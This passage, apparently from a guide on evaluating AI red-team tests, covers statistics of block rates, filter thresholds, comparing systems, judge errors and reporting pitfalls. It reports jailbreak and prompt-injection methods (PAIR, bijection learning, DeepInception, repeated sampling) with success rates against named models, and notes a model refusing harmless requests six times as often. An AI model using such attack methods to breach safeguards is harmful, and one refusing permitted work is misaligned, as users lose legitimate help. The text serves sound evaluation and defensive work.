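Claude Sonnet 5 looks slightly stricter than Claude Opus 4.8 in its refusals for toxins, although the intervals overlap. The difference is clear for the harmless sequences, which Sonnet 5 refused nearly six times as often.

#### A policy engine tested both ways

Researchers can test a policy check for both blocking and usefulness. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, describe a Google system that writes a policy for each task from the user's request and checks every tool call against it. They compared it with no policy and with a simple list of permitted tools, using four AI models.

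Pairing tasks from a benchmark of 97 short tasks with attackers' goals produced 949 combinations. Sapien blocked 93.2% to 95.2% of these, depending on the model, and the simple list blocked 82.7% to 86.8%. Without an attack, agents using Sapien completed one to five fewer of the 97 tasks than agents with no policy, while those using the simple list completed up to two fewer. Sapien's extra protection therefore came with a small drop in completed tasks.

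Results were worse on a benchmark with longer tasks, where the attackers' goals involved tools that the task needed. Sapien blocked 64.6% of 212 combinations there, compared with 32.4% for the simple list. Its task success rate was within 4% of the rate with no policy. A single block rate for Sapien would again depend on the mix of short and long tasks.

The researchers assumed that the attacker fully controlled the agent, and counted a combination as blocked only if they judged that no sequence of permitted calls could reach the goal. These percentages therefore differ from ordinary block rates, because this standard is harder to meet than stopping one particular attempt. The 949 combinations also share tasks and goals, so they provide less evidence than 949 independent ones would. One goal, which only required the agent to output a sentence, accounted for 36% of the successful attacks.

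Sapien's results also show that wrongful denials should be counted in tasks as well as calls. On the short benchmark, without attackers, the check denied 54 calls in 388 task runs. The denials affected 20 runs (5.2%), and 11 of those failed (2.8% of all runs), though some might have failed anyway. On the long benchmark, with one of the models, the check denied 233 calls in 108 tasks. That count alone would make the long tasks look far more disrupted than the short ones, but the agent recovered from 84% of the denials within one retry.

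### Threshold curves

Some filters give each request a risk score instead of a yes-or-no answer. The operator chooses a threshold and denies every request that scores at or above it. Lowering the threshold makes the filter stricter, which stops more attacks but denies more legitimate requests. A *threshold curve* plots the share of attacks denied against the share of legitimate requests denied for every possible threshold. Statisticians call it a receiver operating characteristic, or ROC, curve.

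*FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that gives scores from 0 to 100 and suggests thresholds of 20 for strict use, 40 for moderate use and 60 for loose use. Suppose an operator adds such a filter to the system in the invented test and runs it on the 30 breaches and on 1,000 legitimate requests. The results below are also invented.

| Threshold | Earlier breaches stopped | Block rate for the 3,000 attempts | Legitimate requests denied |
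|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0 of 30 | 99.0% | 0 of 1,000 |
| 60 | 12 of 30 | 99.4% | 2 of 1,000 (0.2%) |
| 40 | 21 of 30 | 99.7% | 15 of 1,000 (1.5%) |
| 20 | 27 of 30 | 99.9% | 90 of 1,000 (9.0%) |

An operator who considered only the block rate would choose the threshold of 20, but that threshold denies many more legitimate requests for each extra attack it stops. Suppose the system receives 1,000 attacks for every million legitimate requests. Lowering the threshold from 40 to 20 would stop about two more attacks and deny 75,000 more legitimate requests, which is worthwhile only if a breach is at least 37,500 times as harmful as a wrongful denial. Lowering it from 60 to 40 would stop three more attacks and deny 13,000 more legitimate requests, which is worthwhile if a breach is at least about 4,300 times as harmful.

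Each point on the curve is uncertain. Even if the breaches were independent, stopping 27 of 30 would give an interval from 74% to 97% for the share stopped. But the breaches came from only six attackers, and the 12 that the filter stops at a threshold of 60 might all be attacker A's. If so, they are closer to one observation than to 12. The table also assumes that attackers don't adapt to the filter, and those who do would probably get through more often.

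The operator should choose the threshold on one set of data and measure the rates on another, because the threshold that performs best on a small sample does so partly by luck. Ding and colleagues chose thresholds using 400 examples of each type and tested them on a separate set of 4,000. Half the test examples were harmless, and the rest were divided equally among four levels of severity. The strict definition counted all four levels as unsafe, while the loose definition counted only the two most severe, which made up 25% of the test examples.

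Accuracy here is the F1 score, which combines the share of unsafe content that a filter catches with the share of its denials that are correct. For user prompts, the filter Qwen3Guard scored 83.0% under the strict definition and 67.1% under the loose one, while FlexGuard scored 84.0% and 78.3%. The smaller share of unsafe examples under the loose definition may explain part of these declines, because a filter that denies everything would score 66.67% under the strict definition and 40% under the loose one.

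Two other filters, LlamaGuard3 and WildGuard, scored exactly 66.67% in some of the strict tests, and WildGuard scored 54.55% in a moderate one. Both are the F1 scores for denying everything in those tests, so the thresholds chosen for these filters probably made them deny every example, as APort Vault did at Level 5. Reporting a wrongful-denial rate of 100% next to the F1 score would have made the problem obvious, because an F1 score of 66.67% doesn't look unusual by itself.

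## Comparing the block rates of two systems

Testers often want to know whether one system is harder to breach than another, or whether an update has helped. Suppose a new version of the system in the invented test also faces 3,000 attempts, and 15 succeed. Its breach rate is 0.5%, half the old version's 1%, and its block rate is 99.5% instead of 99.0%. The difference of half a percentage point needs its own confidence interval.

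### The interval for a difference

When two tests are independent, the variances of their rates add up. The standard error of the difference is therefore:

SE(difference) = √[*p̂*₁(1 − *p̂*₁)/*n*₁ + *p̂*₂(1 − *p̂*₂)/*n*₂]

If all the attempts are independent, the standard error of the difference is 0.22 percentage points, and the normal 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.06 to 0.94 points. The interval excludes zero, so the difference is *statistically significant* at the 5% level. The *P value*, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if the true rates were equal, is 0.025.

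The normal approximation is unreliable for rates near 0% or 100%, as it is for a single system. Newcombe's method uses the Wilson limits of each rate instead. If *d* is the difference and *l* and *u* are the lower and upper limits, then:

lower limit = *d* − √[(*p̂*₁ − *l*₁)² + (*u*₂ − *p̂*₂)²]

upper limit = *d* + √[(*u*₁ − *p̂*₁)² + (*p̂*₂ − *l*₂)²]

For the two versions, this interval runs from 0.06 to 0.97 points, so the choice of method barely matters. The choice mattered more in the small medical trials that Flandre (2011) reanalyzed in *Statistical Methods in Recent HIV Noninferiority Trials*. In one trial with about 85 patients per group, 98.8% of each group responded to treatment. The normal interval for the difference was −3.3 to 3.3 points, while another standard method gave −6.7 to 6.8.

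Flandre's 11 trials were designed to show that a new treatment was not worse than the old one by more than a margin chosen in advance. In two of them, the normal interval supported that conclusion and the three other methods did not. A developer who wants to show that an update hasn't weakened a system should also choose a margin in advance and check that the whole interval for the difference lies within it. Finding no significant difference is not enough, because a small test can easily miss a large change.

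The difference between two systems can be significant even when their separate intervals overlap, so checking for overlap, as readers often do, can miss it. Here the Wilson intervals overlap (0.70% to 1.42% for the old version and 0.30% to 0.82% for the new one), but the difference is significant. Two normal intervals stop overlapping only when the difference exceeds 1.96 × (SE₁ + SE₂), but the difference is significant once it exceeds 1.96 × √(SE₁² + SE₂²), which is always smaller.

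Two 95% confidence intervals can overlap even when the P value for the difference is below 0.05. Greenland and colleagues give the example of intervals from 1.04 to 4.96 and from 4.16 to 19.84, for which the P value is 0.03. They add that the P value is below 0.05 if the two intervals don't overlap, and above 0.05 if one interval contains the other's estimate. The second rule can fail when both systems are tested with the same attackers or prompts, because the two results are then correlated.

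Clustering changes the conclusion for the invented versions. If both have the design effect of 7.6 estimated earlier, the standard error rises from 0.22 to 0.62 points and the normal interval runs from −0.7 to 1.7 points, so the new version could be better or worse than the old one.

### How many attempts a comparison needs

A tester can work out the necessary size before starting. *Power* is the probability that a test will find a significant difference when a difference of a given size really exists. Let *δ* be the true difference. The observed difference has to exceed *z*(α) standard errors to count as significant. It varies around *δ*, so it exceeds that threshold 80% of the time if *δ* lies another 0.84 standard errors above it:

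*δ* = [*z*(α) + 0.84] × SE

Replacing SE with the formula for two equal groups and solving for *n* gives the number of independent attempts per system:

*n* = [*z*(α) + 0.84]² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / *δ*²

For a fall from 1% to 0.5%, the last two parts come to 0.014875 / 0.000025, or 595. A one-sided test, which looks only for an improvement, has a *z*(α) of 1.645 and needs about 3,679 attempts per system. A two-sided test, which looks for a change in either direction, has a *z*(α) of 1.96 and needs about 4,670. Kaur gives the same figures. The one-sided test is reasonable if the only question is whether the new version is better, but the tester should choose it before seeing the results.

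With 3,000 independent attempts per system, a one-sided test has 73% power and a two-sided test has 61%. Clustering lowers the power because it multiplies the required number of attempts by the design effect.

| Clustering | Design effect | Attempts per system, one-sided | Attempts per system, two-sided | Fall from 1% that 3,000 per system can detect, two-sided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3,679 | 4,670 | to 0.40% |
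| Groups of 10, *ρ* = 0.1 | 1.9 | 7,000 | 8,900 | to 0.22% |
| Groups of 25, *ρ* = 0.1 | 3.4 | 12,500 | 15,900 | to 0.04% |
| As in the invented test | 7.6 | 28,100 | 35,700 | none |

In the last row, even if nobody could breach the new version, the comparison would be significant only about half the time. Counting attackers leads to a similar conclusion. Fisher's exact test, which compares two counts without the normal approximation, gives a P value of 0.027 if 6 of 60 attackers breach the old version and none of another 60 breach the new one. If only 5 breach the old version, the P value is 0.057.

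Comparing two systems takes many more attempts than setting an upper bound for one. Guarding against a false all-clear at a breach rate of 1% takes 299 clean attempts, while detecting a halving of that rate takes more than ten times as many attempts. Kaur simulated the power of eight public safety test sets to detect such a halving and found that it ranged from 15% for a set of 250 prompts to 59% for one of 2,100. At a breach rate of 8%, half of the sets had enough power. Kaur assumed these breach rates instead of measuring them, and two of the sets don't measure harmful responses, so the results reflect the sets' sizes more than their quality.

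### Testing both systems with the same attackers

If the same people attack both versions, differences in skill largely cancel out. The variance of the difference becomes:

Var(*A* − *B*) = Var(*A*) + Var(*B*) − 2 Cov(*A*, *B*)

The covariance is positive if the attackers who do well against one version also do well against the other. Suppose the 60 attackers in the invented test make 50 attempts at each version, with these results:

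| Attacker | Breaches of old version | Breaches of new version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 5 | 7 |
| B | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| D | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| E | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| F | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| G | 0 | 3 | −3 |
| The other 53 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 30 | 15 | 15 |

The clustered standard error of the difference, calculated from the last column, is 0.36 points. If two separate groups of attackers had produced the same counts, the standard error would be 0.56 points. Pairing cuts the variance by 59%. A design with separate groups would need about five times as many people to reach the same precision, although each person would attack only one version.

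The paired interval still runs from −0.20 to 1.20 points, so the improvement isn't significant. A *sign-flip test* shows how little evidence there is. If the versions were equally secure, each attacker's difference would be as likely to be negative as positive, so the test reverses the signs in every possible combination and counts how often the total is at least as far from zero as the observed 15. That happens in 8 of the 32 combinations, for a P value of 0.25. Only five attackers' results changed, so the lowest possible two-sided P value is 2/32, or 0.06, and no pattern of results among them could have been significant. The test should flip the sign of each attacker's total, not of individual attempts, to allow for clustering. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides free software for this test.

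When each prompt is sent once to each system, testers commonly use *McNemar's test*, which counts only the prompts on which the results differ. Suppose that, of 3,000 independent prompts, 10 breach both versions, 20 breach only the old one and 5 breach only the new one. The totals are again 30 and 15. If the versions were equally secure, each of the 25 differing prompts would be equally likely to have breached either one. A split of 20 to 5 then has a P value of 0.004, compared with 0.025 for an unpaired comparison. *ASPI* (2026), a study of prompt injection, combines McNemar's test with a bootstrap that resamples matched cases. It is useful to report an interval as well, because the test doesn't give the size of the difference.

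Ordinary benchmarks provide good evidence that pairing helps. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the variance of a paired difference was usually close to the variance of one model's score, which is about half the variance of an unpaired difference. Averaging repeated answers to each question reduced the variance further. On a coding benchmark with 164 questions, two typical models had to differ by about 11 points for an unpaired comparison to be significant, 8 points for a paired one, and 2 to 4 points for a paired one with averaging. In an example by Miller with 198 questions, taking 10 answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. The gains may be smaller in red-team tests, because systems with few breaches may not fail on the same prompts.

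#### Order, assignment and hidden names

People who attack two systems learn from the first. If everyone starts with the old version, their experience may make the new version look weaker than it is, while fatigue could have the opposite effect. A tester can balance the order by randomly assigning half of the attackers to start with each version. This removes the average effect of learning only if learning helps equally in both directions. Someone who finds a weakness in the old version may use it immediately on the new one, while someone who starts with the new version may learn nothing useful if it is harder to attack.

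If such carry-over is likely, assigning each person to one system at random is safer. The tester loses the benefit of pairing but can recover some of it by running a practice round, matching attackers with similar scores, and randomly assigning one of each pair to each system. Letting participants choose their targets, as the 2026 competition did, does not give the protection of random assignment.

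The competition hid the models' names, which prevents people from trying harder against a famous model or giving up on one with a strong reputation. Judges can also have expectations about a model or attack, so *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) recommends that studies state whether reviewers knew which one they were assessing.

Hidden names also let a red-team tester check the comparison by entering one system under two names. The true difference is then zero, so a clear difference between the two block rates would suggest a fault in the assignment, the judging or the statistics. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) similarly compares two samples from the same model.

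#### Replaying old attacks

Replaying saved attacks on a new version takes little effort and keeps the prompts identical, but the comparison is biased if the tester saved only the successful ones. Those attacks worked on the old version at least once, partly through luck. Suppose a tester replays the 30 breaches from the invented test, and 15 work again on the old version while 3 work on the new one. The fair comparison is between 15 and 3, a reduction of 80%. Comparing 3 with the original 30 would overstate the reduction as 90%.

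Even then, the attackers developed these attacks against the old version and had no chance to adapt them to the new one. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish attacks tuned on the target from those transferred from elsewhere, and the success rates of the two estimate different quantities. They also warn that training the later version on a test's contents makes the test invalid for comparing versions. A new version trained on the 30 saved attacks might block all of them and still be easy to breach in other ways.

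Replays are therefore good for checking that known weaknesses stay fixed. To compare security more generally, the tester needs attackers who work on both versions from the start. The tester can then replay each set of new attacks on both versions, so that neither faces only attacks developed for the other.

### Many comparisons and uncertain rankings

The number of pairs to compare grows quickly with the number of systems. Seven models make 21 pairs, and the 13 models in the 2026 competition make 78. If all 13 were equally secure, a tester who checked every pair at the 5% level would expect to find about four significant differences by chance.

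*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) compares seven models with 250 prompts each and reports significant differences for 14 of the 21 pairs. It does not correct for multiple comparisons, on the grounds that the study is exploratory. Chance alone would produce about one significant pair, so most of the 14 differences are probably real, but readers can't tell which ones might be due to chance.

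*Holm's method* keeps the chance of any false difference below 5%. It multiplies the smallest of *m* P values by *m*, the next by *m* − 1, and so on, and stops at the first result above 0.05. The *Benjamini-Hochberg method* is less strict, because it limits only the expected share of false differences among those declared significant. It works well for finding differences worth investigating, while Holm's method is better when even one false claim would do serious harm. A tester who names a single main comparison in advance doesn't need to correct its P value.

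Chandrahas applied Holm's method to the published scores of nine models on MMLU, a benchmark with 14,042 questions. After correction for all 36 pairs, three of the eight gaps between adjacent models in the ranking (0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points) were not significant, though each would have been if tested alone. The comparison was unpaired because the models' answers to individual questions weren't public. A paired comparison might have found more of the gaps significant.

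Rankings of very secure systems are even less certain. If ten systems all had a true breach rate of 1% and each faced 3,000 independent attempts, the best would typically show a rate of about 0.7% and the worst about 1.3%, almost twice as high. A tester can show this uncertainty by resampling the attackers thousands of times, ranking the systems each time, and reporting the range of ranks for each system. The precision of a comparison also depends on how strongly the two systems' results are correlated, which error bars for individual systems don't show. Wang points out that this correlation differs from pair to pair.

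### When two rates are comparable

Even a precise comparison is misleading if the rates measure different things. In a position paper for the machine learning conference NeurIPS 2025, Chouldechova and colleagues set out two conditions that together make attack success rates comparable. The first, *conceptual coherence*, is that the quantities the two rates are meant to measure can sensibly be compared. The second, *measurement validity*, is that each observed rate measures its intended quantity accurately. This can fail if, for example, the judge makes more mistakes on one system than on the other. Making the test larger doesn't fix a failure of either condition.

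Measuring both rates with the same procedure doesn't guarantee a valid comparison, as the example of a model trained on the test shows. The same procedure isn't always necessary either, since a fair comparison of English and French systems requires different prompts. Chouldechova and colleagues also criticize comparisons between types of harm. If a system fails more often on adult content than on hate speech, the adult-content requests in the test may simply have been harder to block.

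#### One response against 392

Chouldechova and colleagues' main example is a comparison of two attack methods. Huang and colleagues reported that their own method succeeded on 89% of harmful requests to a Llama 2 model, compared with 31% for an older method called GCG. They generated one response per request for GCG, but 392 for their own method, from which a scoring model chose the most promising one for the judge. If each response had a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 independent responses would succeed 98% of the time. These success rates therefore don't establish which method is more effective. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another.

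They then repeated the experiment with 49 responses for each request at each model setting. The success rate for a single response stayed near 20% at most settings. But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 rose as the responses became more random, because more requests then had a small chance of success instead of almost none. Most of the apparent advantage came from combining varied responses with many tries.

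In a second rerun, Chouldechova and colleagues revisited a study of 17 jailbreak methods that allowed about 50 tries per request but tried the unmodified requests only once. They sent 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, using a setting that makes responses highly random. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best jailbreak in the original study had a reported success rate of 88% on that model, and most of the others were below 60%.

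The two figures come from different judges, so the researchers don't compare them directly. Sampling error alone gives the 83% figure an interval from 76% to 88%. The judge, a classifier, may also have counted too many responses as successes. When Nguyen and colleagues sampled 100 responses to each of 50 unmodified requests, the same classifier counted 80% of the requests as successes. The figure was 50% when a language model scored the answers for how specific and convincing they were, and about 42% in an informal manual review. Repeating an unmodified request is clearly a strong baseline, but the evidence doesn't establish that it equals the best jailbreak.

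#### What an evaluator can still claim

Some evaluators don't want to measure relative safety. They may only want to describe what happened, for example that attackers breached one system in 30 of 3,000 attempts and another in 15 of 3,000, or to show that a breach is possible. Chouldechova and colleagues accept both kinds of claim and exempt tests that serve as an "existence proof" from their argument. But evaluators go beyond describing what happened if they conclude that the second system is safer, or publish the two rates as a ranking that readers will take to mean this.

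Another reply is that the two conditions are sufficient but not always necessary, because a comparison can still be valid when a mismatch puts the better-performing system at a disadvantage. If a system allows fewer breaches even though its attackers had the same skill, more tries and better rewards, the mismatch strengthens the conclusion that it is more secure. To draw this conclusion, the evaluator has to know the direction of every important mismatch, which is often difficult.

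#### Matched budgets and baselines

Nguyen and colleagues show how much the attempt budget can matter. In October 2026 they reported tests of eight attack methods on three small open models, using 50 requests. Against the model Vicuna, a method called rewriting succeeded on 64% of requests with up to 25 responses per request, and one called DeepInception succeeded on 32% with one response per request. When the researchers allowed each method at most five responses per request, rewriting's success rate fell to 16% and DeepInception's rose to 66%.

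The researchers don't claim that either difference is statistically significant, and they didn't repeat the full experiment. Treating the requests as independent and the methods as unpaired gives normal-approximation intervals of 13 to 51 points for the first difference and 33 to 67 points for the second, so the choice of requests probably doesn't explain the reversal. The budget may not fully explain it either, because changing the budget also cut rewriting from five separate searches to one.

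Testers should compare an attack with a *matched baseline*, in which the unmodified requests get the same model settings and number of responses as the attack. For example, they should compare an attack that gets five responses per request with asking the plain question five times, as well as once. They should also keep the result for each request, so they can make paired comparisons and identify the goals that needed no attack. Even with equal numbers of responses, an attack may take more computation than the baseline, since some methods use extra models or long calculations to prepare each attempt.

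A tester comparing two systems can give attackers the same budget for each goal on both systems and report the results at several budgets. The tester should also send both systems the plain harmful requests, because a difference that appears without any attack reflects how often the models refuse such requests, not how well they resist skilled attackers.

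## Counting and reporting errors

The intervals so far assume that every recorded breach is real and that every other attempt failed. But judges make mistakes, and when breaches are rare, even an accurate judge can report more false breaches than real ones.

### How judge errors change the rate

Let *p* be the true breach rate. A judge's *sensitivity*, *s*, is the share of real breaches that it flags, and its *false-alarm rate*, *f*, is the share of blocked attempts that it wrongly flags. Real breaches make up a share *p* of all attempts, so correctly flagged breaches make up *sp*. Blocked attempts make up 1 − *p*, so false alarms make up *f*(1 − *p*). The observed breach rate, *q*, is the sum:

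*q* = *sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)

The table uses a judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%.

| True breach rate | Observed breach rate | Share of flagged attempts that are real breaches |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00% | 0% |
| 0.1% | 1.09% | 8% |
| 0.2% | 1.18% | 15% |
| 1% | 1.89% | 48% |
| 10% | 9.90% | 91% |

At a true rate of 0.2%, 3,000 attempts would include about six real breaches. The judge would flag five of them, along with 30 blocked attempts, so the observed rate would be about 1.18%, almost six times the true one. Halving the true rate to 0.1% would lower the observed rate by only 8%, so a large improvement in security could go unnoticed. Making more attempts wouldn't correct the error, because the observed rate would converge on 1.18%.

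A judge's overall accuracy doesn't reveal this problem. When the true rate is 0.2%, this judge labels 99.0% of attempts correctly, but a judge that never flagged anything would label 99.8% correctly.

### Correcting the rate

Solving the equation for *p* gives a correction, which epidemiologists also use for imperfect medical tests:

*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

To use this correction, a tester has to estimate *s* and *f* from attempts that people have checked carefully. Suppose an automated judge counted the 30 breaches in the invented test, where *q* is 1%. In a separate check, the judge flagged 45 of 50 known breaches (*s* = 90%) and 4 of 1,000 attempts known to have failed (*f* = 0.4%). The corrected breach rate is (1% − 0.4%) / (90% − 0.4%), or 0.67%.

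The corrected rate depends on three estimates, and each adds to its variance:

Var(*p̂*) ≈ [Var(*q̂*) + *p*² × Var(*ŝ*) + (1 − *p*)² × Var(*f̂*)] / (*s* − *f*)²

With the clustered standard error of 0.50 percentage points for *q*, the corrected rate has a standard error of 0.60 points. The observed rate contributes 86% of the variance, the false-alarm rate 13% and the sensitivity less than 1%. When breaches are rare, testers should therefore check a judge mostly on attempts known to have failed.

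The normal interval would run from −0.5% to 1.9%, but a breach rate can't be negative. Newcombe's method, used in the previous section for the difference between two systems, works better. Applying it to *q* − *f*, with the Wilson limits for each, and dividing by *s* − *f* gives an interval from 0% to 2.4%. If the sensitivity were only 79%, the low end of its interval, the upper limit would be 2.8%. The uncorrected interval was 0.39% to 2.56%, so the main change is at the lower end. A thousand checked attempts can't rule out a false-alarm rate of 1%, which would account for all 30 breaches.

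Checking every flagged attempt by hand is often easier. Thirty attempts take little time to review, and if reviewers confirm them all, there are no false alarms to correct for. Missed breaches are harder to find because they could be among any of the 2,970 other attempts. If reviewers checked 300 of these at random and found no breaches, the upper limit from the rule of three would still be about 1% of the 2,970, or nearly 30 missed breaches. Reviewing the attempts that the judge rated borderline would probably uncover more breaches than random checks would, but the tester also needs a random sample to estimate how many remain.

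When the judge flags nothing, the tester can divide the upper bound by the judge's sensitivity. For 3,000 independent attempts, the bound of 0.10% becomes 0.11% at a sensitivity of 90% and 0.20% at 50%.

Some tests can avoid most of these errors. In the bank example, a program can check whether money left the account, which is much more reliable than asking a model whether a conversation looks harmful.

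### When error rates differ between systems

The correction fails if the judge's error rates on the system under test differ from those measured in the check. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true attack success rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each, yet the average observed rate is 46% for one system and 60% for the other.

These figures imply that the judge flags 76% of real successes and 16% of failures on the first system, which gives an observed rate of (0.5 × 0.76) + (0.5 × 0.16) = 0.46. On the second system, it flags 90% and 30%, which gives 0.60. Correcting each rate with that system's own *s* and *f* gives 50% for both, but using the same values for both systems would leave a false difference.

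At low breach rates, a much smaller mismatch in the judge's false-alarm rates is enough to make two systems with the same true rate look different. If both systems have a true breach rate of 0.2% and the judge's sensitivity is 90%, false-alarm rates of 0.5% and 1% give observed breach rates of 0.68% and 1.18%.

Chouldechova and colleagues cite evidence that such mismatches occur. Researchers who tested Claude 2.1 found that two of their judges often misclassified one of its safe behaviors as harmful, but rarely made this mistake with other models. Other researchers found that model judges favor their own outputs. Judge errors also depend on the type of attack, because some attacks cause garbled or invented answers that judges mistake for successes. Studies seldom report a judge's performance separately for each system. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting it for each system and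 each attack method.

The choice of judge can also affect which attack looks strongest. Nguyen and colleagues scored eight attack methods with three automated judges. One method used translation. A judge that checked only for refusal phrases counted 144 of its 150 cases as successes (96.0%), a trained classifier counted 94 (62.7%), and a language model with detailed scoring instructions counted 4 (2.7%). This method ranked first of the eight with two of the judges and last with the third.

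The researchers point out that disagreement alone doesn't show which judge is right. But they read the 50 answers that the classifier's scoring process had selected for one of the models, and 31 only translated the request back into English, so the low count is probably closer to the truth. The model judge wasn't always the strictest, since it counted 56 successes for another method where the classifier counted none.

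Nguyen and colleagues also warn that choosing the best of many responses can amplify false alarms. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, independently. If a test counts a goal as reached when the judge flags any of 100 responses, it will count 63% of the goals that no response reached. A tester should therefore check the judge on the whole procedure, including the selection step, not just on single responses.

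### Numerators and denominators that don't match

The other common errors would occur even with a perfect judge. One of the simplest is to divide a count of one thing by a count of another. The APort Vault publicity, for example, applied the Level 1 success rate to attempts at all five levels. A related error is to give a rate without its unit. The unit matters because the 2026 competition's breach rate was 3.2% per chat but 12.8% per submission.

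Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 counts harmful results by prompt (4 of 328), although the model answered each prompt five times. Kaur notes that users receive individual responses, so a claim about deployment needs the number of harmful responses, which the card leaves out.

The published figures limit what the missing number could be. If a prompt counted once any of its five responses was harmful, the four prompts produced between 4 and 20 harmful responses. The rate per response in the test was then between 0.24% and 1.22%, compared with 1.22% per prompt. Reporting the number of harmful responses would have given the exact rate.

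A report should state the unit for both the numerator and the denominator, as in "4 of 328 prompts, with five responses each". If one unit contains several of another, the report should give the total for each.

### Time-outs, empty answers and other exclusions

An attempt may produce no clear result because the system times out or returns nothing, the attacker's software sends a malformed message, or the test's records are incomplete. Leaving out these attempts changes the block rate, and the effect can be large when some systems have more of them than others.

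An empty response to an attack is a block, so it belongs in the denominator of the breach rate. The security company Reco found nearly identical safety scores for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, but Fable 5 returned an empty response 61% of the time and Opus 4.8 only 1% of the time. If each model faced 1,000 attacks and 20 succeeded, each would have a breach rate of 2%. A tester who dropped empty responses as invalid would instead report 20 of 390 (5.1%) for Fable 5 and 20 of 990 (2.0%) for Opus 4.8.

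Time-outs can make a block rate misleadingly high. Endor Labs, a security company that tests whether models write safe code, found that Fable 5 had more time-outs than any other combination of model and software it had tried. The time-outs lowered the model's score on that benchmark because unfinished code fails. In a red-team test that counts every non-breach as blocked, the same time-outs would raise the block rate and make a slow system look secure, even if attackers could succeed by waiting longer.

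It is reasonable to count every attempt that reached the system and exclude those that never did. If 500 of the 3,000 attempts in the invented test had been malformed messages that could not have worked, the breach rate would be 30 of 2,500, or 1.2%, rather than 1%. If some attempts reached the system but their outcomes are unknown, the tester can calculate the rate once with all of them counted as blocked and again with all of them counted as breaches. When breaches are rare, a few unknown outcomes can change the rate substantially. With 30 known breaches and 30 unknown outcomes in 3,000 attempts, the rate would be between 1% and 2%.

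Independent testers of Fable 5 faced a similar choice, because the model sometimes hands a request over to Claude Opus 4.8. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, this happened on roughly 8% of tasks in one set of tests by Artificial Analysis, which included the substitute answers in its scores. Another firm, Vals AI, published two sets of scores, one that included the substitute answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. Publishing both is better because readers can choose the score that fits their use. Testers should set the exclusion rule before anyone sees the results, and report how many attempts they excluded for each reason.

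### Stopping at a convenient moment

A tester who can decide when to stop can influence the result without altering any data. Suppose a developer tests a system in batches of 300 attempts, makes a small change after every batch with a breach, and publishes the first batch without one. By the rule of three, that batch supports a breach rate below 1%. But if the changes have no effect and the true rate stays at 1%, each batch has a 4.9% chance of having no breaches, and ten batches have about a 40% chance of including at least one such batch.

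Repeated checking also distorts comparisons. If two systems are equally secure, a single test at the 5% level finds a significant difference 5% of the time. If the tester checks at five evenly spaced points and stops at the first significant difference, the chance of a false positive rises to about 14%. With ten checks it is about 19%.

Fixing the number of attackers and attempts in advance solves both problems. A tester who wants to be able to stop early can use a stricter threshold at each check. With five checks, requiring a P value below about 0.016 each time keeps the overall chance of finding a false difference at 5%. After a series of fixes, the developer should report all the batches and run a new test of a fixed size on the final version. It is sensible to stop a test because attackers have found a serious weakness, but the report should then describe the weakness and not present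 the block rate up to that point as the result of a completed test.

### Quoting the best of many configurations

Results can vary widely with the settings of the attack tool and the AI system. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) tested two families of automated attacks, PAIR and bijection learning, on 100 harmful requests. The last column gives the share of requests on which at least one configuration succeeded.

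| Attack and target model | Configurations | Average success rate | Best configuration | At least one configuration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral-7B | 9 | 39.7% | 69% | 88% |
| PAIR, Qwen3-0.6B | 9 | 51.6% | 75% | 93% |
| Bijection learning, Mistral-7B | 36 | 15.9% | 81% | 100% |
| Bijection learning, Qwen3-0.6B | 36 | 7.1% | 52% | 85% |
| Bijection learning, Llama-3.1-8B | 36 | 2.7% | 17% | 43% |

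For bijection learning against Mistral-7B, a researcher could report 16%, 81% or 100% from the same data. Maple and colleagues propose publishing the success rate for every configuration, along with the three summary figures in the table. They also propose a *variant sensitivity measure*, which is the best rate minus the average rate, divided by the best rate. Here it is (81 − 15.9) / 81, or 0.80. A value of zero would mean that all configurations did equally well.

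Publishing every rate is an improvement, but the summary figures need care. The average depends on which configurations the researcher chose to include, so adding several useless ones would lower it and raise the sensitivity measure. The last column also reflects a larger attempt budget, because each request to the bijection models was tried 36 times. Simply repeating the best configuration might have produced some of the increase from 81% to 100%. More tries also bring more false alarms. If the judge wrongly flagged 1% of harmless responses, it would flag about 30% of requests over 36 tries even if no attack succeeded, so the 43% for Llama-3.1-8B is hard to interpret.

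Choosing the configuration with the best result also exaggerates its success rate. If 36 configurations all had a true success rate of 50% and were each tested on 100 independent requests, the best would typically score about 60%. As with filter thresholds, the tester should measure the chosen configuration on new data.

Developers have the opposite incentive, to quote the configuration with the best block rate. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 gave a prompt injection success rate of 0% across 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200. With safeguards, 57.1% succeeded within 200. Anthropic published all of these figures, but quoting only the 0%, though accurate, would give a badly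 misleading impression of the model.

### Too many decimals, and zeros without a bound

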